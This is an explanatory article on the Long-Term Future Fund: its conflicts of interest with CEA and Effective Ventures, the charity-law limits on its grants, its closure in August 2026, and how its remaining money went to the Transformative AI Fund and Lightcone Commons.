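The charity could also approve grants that benefited itself. EA Funds' *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism* states that neither CEA nor the fund managers took a fee from the funds. But a manager could decide that funding CEA was the best use of a fund's money, and CEA had received grants from both the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

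This conflict was most obvious under Beckstead, who in 2018 recommended money for CEA itself while he sat on the board that had to approve the grants.

CEA had discussed the problem openly the year before, when a forum user asked about Beckstead's other fund, which supported community building. The employee who replied thought that Beckstead was careful and objective, but that donors should expect him to be unintentionally biased towards CEA when it competed with other groups. The employee added that anyone who worried about this and did not know Beckstead well enough to trust him should probably not donate to that fund. This was unusually frank advice from an organisation raising money, but it did not change who approved the grants.

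The same objection came up again after the charity became EV and took in more projects. In *Bad omens in current EA governance*, a forum user who signed as Ludwig accused EV of repeatedly paying grants to itself through the LTFF. The example was $177,000 in July 2021 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Ludwig described as EV's own project.

In the published grant report, Bergal and colleagues wrote that GovAI was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent non-profit. It had asked for $257,000 to cover legal costs and its first salaries. Another funder had provided $80,000, and the LTFF paid the rest. Bergal and colleagues don't mention the charity as the recipient. But GovAI did become one of EV's projects and stayed until 2024, so Ludwig may have been right about where the money ended up. If so, they should have disclosed the connection in the report.

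Ludwig corrected several other errors after readers pointed them out. In the original post, Ludwig claimed that EV's structure existed to give its board central control over EA strategy. Ludwig later accepted that the structure was meant for sharing oversight and services such as operations, but still thought the projects had too little protection from interference.

Another forum user defended EV by arguing that its projects operated largely independently. The user said their leaders were more like chief executives than heads of department, so it made little sense to treat the projects as one organisation. Critics answered that the same five trustees were responsible for every project and could replace its leader. One commenter worried instead that a single board with a dozen projects would supervise each too little.

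If EV's trustees rarely interfered in the projects, as the defence says, they probably did not tell the LTFF's managers to favour GovAI or anyone else. But the conflict of interest remained, because the trustees were responsible for both the fund that gave the money and the project that received it. When both were inside one charity, a grant was legally closer to a transfer between budgets than to a gift to an outsider.

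EA Funds had a policy on conflicts of interest. Its *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* explains how the policy worked at the LTFF's sister fund, which had supported CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation. Fund managers closely associated with an applicant could not advocate for the grant. This reduced the risk of bias when managers chose grants, but the rule applied to managers, and the trustees who approved the payments had their own conflict of interest.

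With the merger in 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) promised that EA Funds would not make grants to cover CEA's operating costs. The earlier policy was less strict, and the Infrastructure Fund had given CEA unrestricted money for its general operations. EA Funds could still make grants that overlapped with CEA's own grantmaking, such as its programme for paying the organisers of EA groups. CEA also carried out the final review of each grant, so donors were relying on CEA to reject any grant to itself that broke the rule.

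## Which legal limits applied to its grants, and why did the fund close?

Charity law allowed the LTFF to fund most of the work its managers cared about, including work by individuals, companies and people abroad, but it attached conditions that took time and legal advice to meet. The fund's scope and the host charity's concern for its reputation ruled out other projects that the law allowed. In August 2026 Parikh announced that the fund was closing, and one reason he gave was the effort of getting unusual grants past these limits.

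### What charity law required

The LTFF's money belonged to a British charity and an American one, so each grant had to comply with the law of the country whose charity paid it.

EV UK's grants had to serve its charitable objects, which were broad and excluded little by themselves. But a purpose counts as charitable only if it benefits the public. In its annual report for 2025, Effective Ventures said this means that the work must have identifiable benefits and that those benefits must go to the public or a section of it. The American charity had to pass a similar test to keep its tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.

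Most AI safety research easily falls within the legal limits, because English law treats research as a form of education if the subject is useful and the results reach the public. A researcher who kept dangerous findings secret would be harder to fund. Someone who simply wanted to study would also be harder to fund, which is why the managers referred Hartree to a private funder in 2021.

Grants to individuals raised a further problem, because a salary benefits the person who receives it. Both legal systems accept this if the private benefit is incidental, meaning a by-product of paying for something useful to the public. For example, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, their write-up of the April 2019 round, the managers recommended $50,000 towards a two-year research post at Harvard for Lucius Caviola. He planned to study the psychology of effective altruism and of longtermism, the view that improving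 the long-term future is a moral priority. Caviola needed an income to do two years of research, so the income was incidental. A salary far above the normal rate for such a job would not have been incidental.

An American charity should also record how it chose each recipient and whether that person has ties to anyone who runs the charity. This mattered for the fund because its managers often knew the applicants.

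A charity may also pay a for-profit company, but only for work that advances a charitable purpose. The American tax authorities expect the charity to control how the company uses the money and to keep records that prove it. This usually means a contract that ties the payment to one project and requires reports.

Habryka's list of model grants by the LTFF and another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes $200,000 that one of the two funds gave to pay three people for four months while they built Manifold Markets, a site where users make forecasts by betting play money. A public forecasting tool is arguably educational, but the grant also helped build a company that its founders own. Before a charity can fund such work, someone has to judge whether the founders' gain is incidental.

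Political work has the strictest rules. Neither charity could support or oppose a party or candidate, whatever the candidate's views on AI. Lobbying for a change in the law is allowed within limits. An English charity may do it to further its charitable purpose, as long as campaigning does not become its only activity. An American charity may lobby if this is not a substantial part of its activities. It can choose to replace that vague test with a fixed limit on lobbying spending: 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million, which it reaches once it spends $17 million on its purposes.

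These limits apply to the whole charity. If the LTFF had paid for lobbying through EV US, it would have used part of an allowance it shared with every other project there.

In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced a new funding platform, Habryka described the LTFF as open to supporting voting reform in the United States. A study comparing voting systems would count as education, while asking legislators to adopt one would count as lobbying. No 501(c)(3) charity could pay for a campaign asking people to vote for a candidate who favoured the reform.

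Finally, donations to EA Funds were restricted to the fund that received them. For example, the LTFF's managers split the cost of Caviola's grant with the EA Meta Fund, which supported effective altruism itself, because some of the research suited that fund better.

### Scope, reputation and what remained possible

The LTFF's scope was narrower than the law required. Protecting the environment is a charitable purpose in England, so EV UK could lawfully have funded work on climate change, but EA Funds had told donors since 2020 that the LTFF would not focus on it. Once people donated on that basis, the charity legally had to use their money for the purpose it had described, so EA Funds could change the scope more easily for future donations than for past ones.

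Effective Ventures (EV) wrote that it made grants only when there was a "clear tie-in" to its charitable objects and core focus areas. The objects were legally binding, but EV chose the focus areas. When CEA rejected Lee's revised proposal in 2019 as outside the fund's "historical scope", it was applying a discretionary limit rather than a legal one.

Reputation is harder to separate from law, because English trustees have a duty not to expose their charity's reputation to undue risk. The law does not specify how much risk is undue, so the trustees had to judge how much bad publicity to risk for a good grant. EV UK listed damage to its reputation first among its key risks in 2025. The precautions it described, such as hiring a public relations consultant, mostly concerned the Charity Commission's inquiry and FTX rather than grants. But having just been through both, the charity had good reason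 to worry about grants that might attract press coverage.

Within these limits, the managers could fund student scholarships, people exploring a new career, extra pay for badly paid academics, and payments to universities to release academics from teaching, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*. Grants could range from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. They did not all have to be outright gifts, and EA Funds expected to get back up to $220,000 of the $1,650,795 that the LTFF granted between November 2020 and spring 2021.

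Both charities could also fund people abroad if they could show how the recipients used the money. But Habryka wrote that in his experience it was "approximately impossible" to send money to Russia or India. A reader in India replied that India's restrictions exempt payments for services, so a research contract might work where a grant would not. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it.

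### Why the managers stopped

The closure became public at 8:58 UTC on 11 August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) launched, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

It is not entirely clear who decided to close the fund. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* presents the closure as EA Funds' own choice. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh wrote that he and the other managers had decided to step back, and had then decided to close the fund because donors had trusted them in particular. Both accounts could be true. CEA had been looking for someone to lead a renamed fund with a new team since at least April, so by August the managers were leaving a fund that CEA already intended to replace. It is not known whether CEA decided to replace the fund before the managers decided to step back.

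Parikh gave several reasons, but stressed that they were his own and that other managers might disagree with some. One was that the LTFF was less needed. Few other funders had supported AI safety in 2017, but others had since set up large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers. Employees of AI companies were also expected to give away billions of dollars, and the LTFF's managers regularly advised new funds that wanted to help spend this money.

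This is a better reason for the managers to leave than for the fund to close. EA Funds opened a similar fund on the same day, partly on the grounds that many institutional funders still consider only larger grants. If that is right, the new funders had not replaced the LTFF as a source of small grants to new projects.

Another reason concerned what makes a good grantmaker. Parikh doubted that a shortage of people to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thought the AI safety community more urgently needed to notice important ideas others had overlooked and act on them quickly. In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and their commitments to the community make it harder for them to change their minds. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did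 the kind of work they funded and made grants on the side.

Watine had drawn the opposite lesson and favoured full-time leadership, but he and Parikh were partly addressing different problems. Watine was concerned with delays, strategy and fundraising. Parikh accepted that CEA's grantmaking benefited from "focused, dedicated capacity", especially for processing many small grants, but he worried more that a well-run fund would miss the best ideas. Their main disagreement was over which model picks better AI safety projects, and neither offered much evidence for his own.

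The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh gave the example of Habryka, who had just started the funding platform Lightcone Commons. He hoped it would help launch many ambitious AI safety projects.

Parikh's last reason was "institutional friction". Most of what the LTFF funded "sat comfortably within what CEA can do". But many of the grants he most wanted to make were legally complex, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Others risked damaging the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. Besides taking up time, these grants exposed CEA to disproportionate risk, which had limited what he was willing to consider.

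He called CEA's caution a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but said "it just isn't the trade I want to make". He understood that other managers felt similarly. He noted that such grants remained within TAIF's scope and that CEA was working on better processes for them.

This last reason probably mattered more than his mild wording suggests. Parikh was staying in grantmaking. He was managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, through which some of the LTFF's managers planned to continue part-time, and he had joined Lightcone Commons as an evaluator. If he had left mainly because other funders had arrived or because he had better uses for his time, it would be odd for him to do the same kind of work elsewhere. Friction with CEA and his preference for part-time grantmaking explain the move better.

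### A new name and a new team

EA Funds could have given the LTFF's name to the new team. Parikh argued against this because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. An entirely different team using the old name would have started with a reputation it had not earned, "for better or worse". A new name would encourage donors and applicants to judge the new fund on its own record. EA Funds agreed that the LTFF's identity was closely tied to the people who ran it.

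Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads TAIF full-time. Parikh agreed to advise it. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund supports new projects by individuals and organisations, usually with $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. Most of its grants aim to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy analysis, forecasting, advocacy or training. A minority may go to other questions that AI raises, such as whether digital minds could be sentient. TAIF does not fund work on biological or nuclear risks unless AI is involved, whereas the LTFF could support work on any threat to the long-term future.

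The new name had a practical drawback. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, had evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and relied on it. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explained that the evaluation's conclusion did not carry over to TAIF, which had a new team and a slightly different remit. Giving What We Can listed TAIF on its donation platform but did not recommend it.

### What happened to the remaining money

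The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and to give about $0.9 million to TAIF as a seed grant.

*Closing the LTFF* describes this plan twice, and the descriptions differ. In one, which still has a placeholder for the new fund's name, the whole balance passes to the new fund, and the LTFF's managers decide how to spend up to three quarters of it, with Lundin making recommendations. In the other, only the seed grant goes to the new fund. The same people control the same shares in both versions, but it is unclear which fund would formally make the larger set of grants.

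Parikh defended the division as faithful to the donors. They had chosen the LTFF's managers, so those managers would allocate most of the remaining money. It would stay within the fund's scope, and the managers would not have to lower their standards much to spend it.

The argument is weaker for the seed grant, because it gave a quarter of the money to a team that the LTFF's donors had never heard of. Parikh replied that the LTFF had been a well-known place where anyone with a promising early-stage project could apply at any time, without an introduction. TAIF would continue this, but without a seed grant it would have to raise money before it could promise any. This is a reasonable case that the grant served the LTFF's purpose, as the restriction on the money required. It does not resolve the objection of a donor who gave because of the managers' judgement, except that the managers used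 that judgement to choose TAIF. Giving What We Can saw the grant as a positive signal, since the managers could have spent the money themselves.

### Lightcone Commons

The managers planned to spend most of the $2.8 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. In a tentative list of funders, Habryka put the LTFF's contribution at about $2 million, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for grants through the fund's usual process.

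Lightcone Commons recruits evaluators who rank projects in the order they would fund them. Each funder then decides which evaluators to follow and how much money to give them, or ranks projects directly. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. For example, if the LTFF was giving away $2 million and the investor Jaan Tallinn $10 million, and both wanted a project to get $60,000, the LTFF would pay $10,000 and Tallinn $50,000. If Tallinn wanted the project to get $90,000, he would pay the extra $30,000 alone.

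This was attractive for a closing fund because its last $2 million could achieve more alongside larger donors' money. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The LTFF's managers had also sent the platform almost all the applications they had permission to share, so those applicants did not need to apply again.

The platform also took over much of the work that had caused friction at CEA. It has a non-profit to pay charitable grants and a separate company to sign contracts with recipients that are not charities. For individuals, its staff decide whether the work is charitable and, if so, provide fiscal sponsorship. Charity law still limited the LTFF to paying for charitable work, because its donors had given the money to a charity. Habryka promised that no funder could veto another's grants, but he warned that the law would sometimes restrict what the platform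 could fund, and he kept the right to refuse a grant himself.

The arrangement created a conflict of interest because Habryka was a manager of the LTFF, the founder of the platform that would receive most of its remaining money, and one of the platform's evaluators. Lightcone Commons normally charges funders 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, on top of their grants. These fees would have been $100,000 on $2 million, but Lightcone waived them for the LTFF. Parikh said this was to avoid any perception of a conflict.

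A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought "many genuine conflicts of interests" would remain. The field is small, so the people choosing grants would probably know many recipients as friends or former colleagues. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The commenter was right that fees were the smaller issue. Tallinn had promised his $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million, so the LTFF's contribution also helped Lightcone by bringing the round closer to that target. The contribution was probably not essential, because the other funders on Habryka's list had tentatively offered about $12.3 million together.

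### What is known since the closure

Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reported that the LTFF's managers intended to allocate the final balance in late 2026. Giving What We Can also planned to give the LTFF a share of the donations that its own fund for catastrophic risks received before October. Although the LTFF had stopped accepting donations from the public, this share may have given its managers slightly more than $3.7 million to spend.

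Habryka had promised Lightcone Commons' first recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the round's grants were decided. Funders then have two months to pay, so some recipients may not receive their money until the new year. The LTFF's final share of the round is unconfirmed.

TAIF has received a seed grant of about $1 million and plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. It has also agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can, probably in early 2027, once it has made enough grants to assess.
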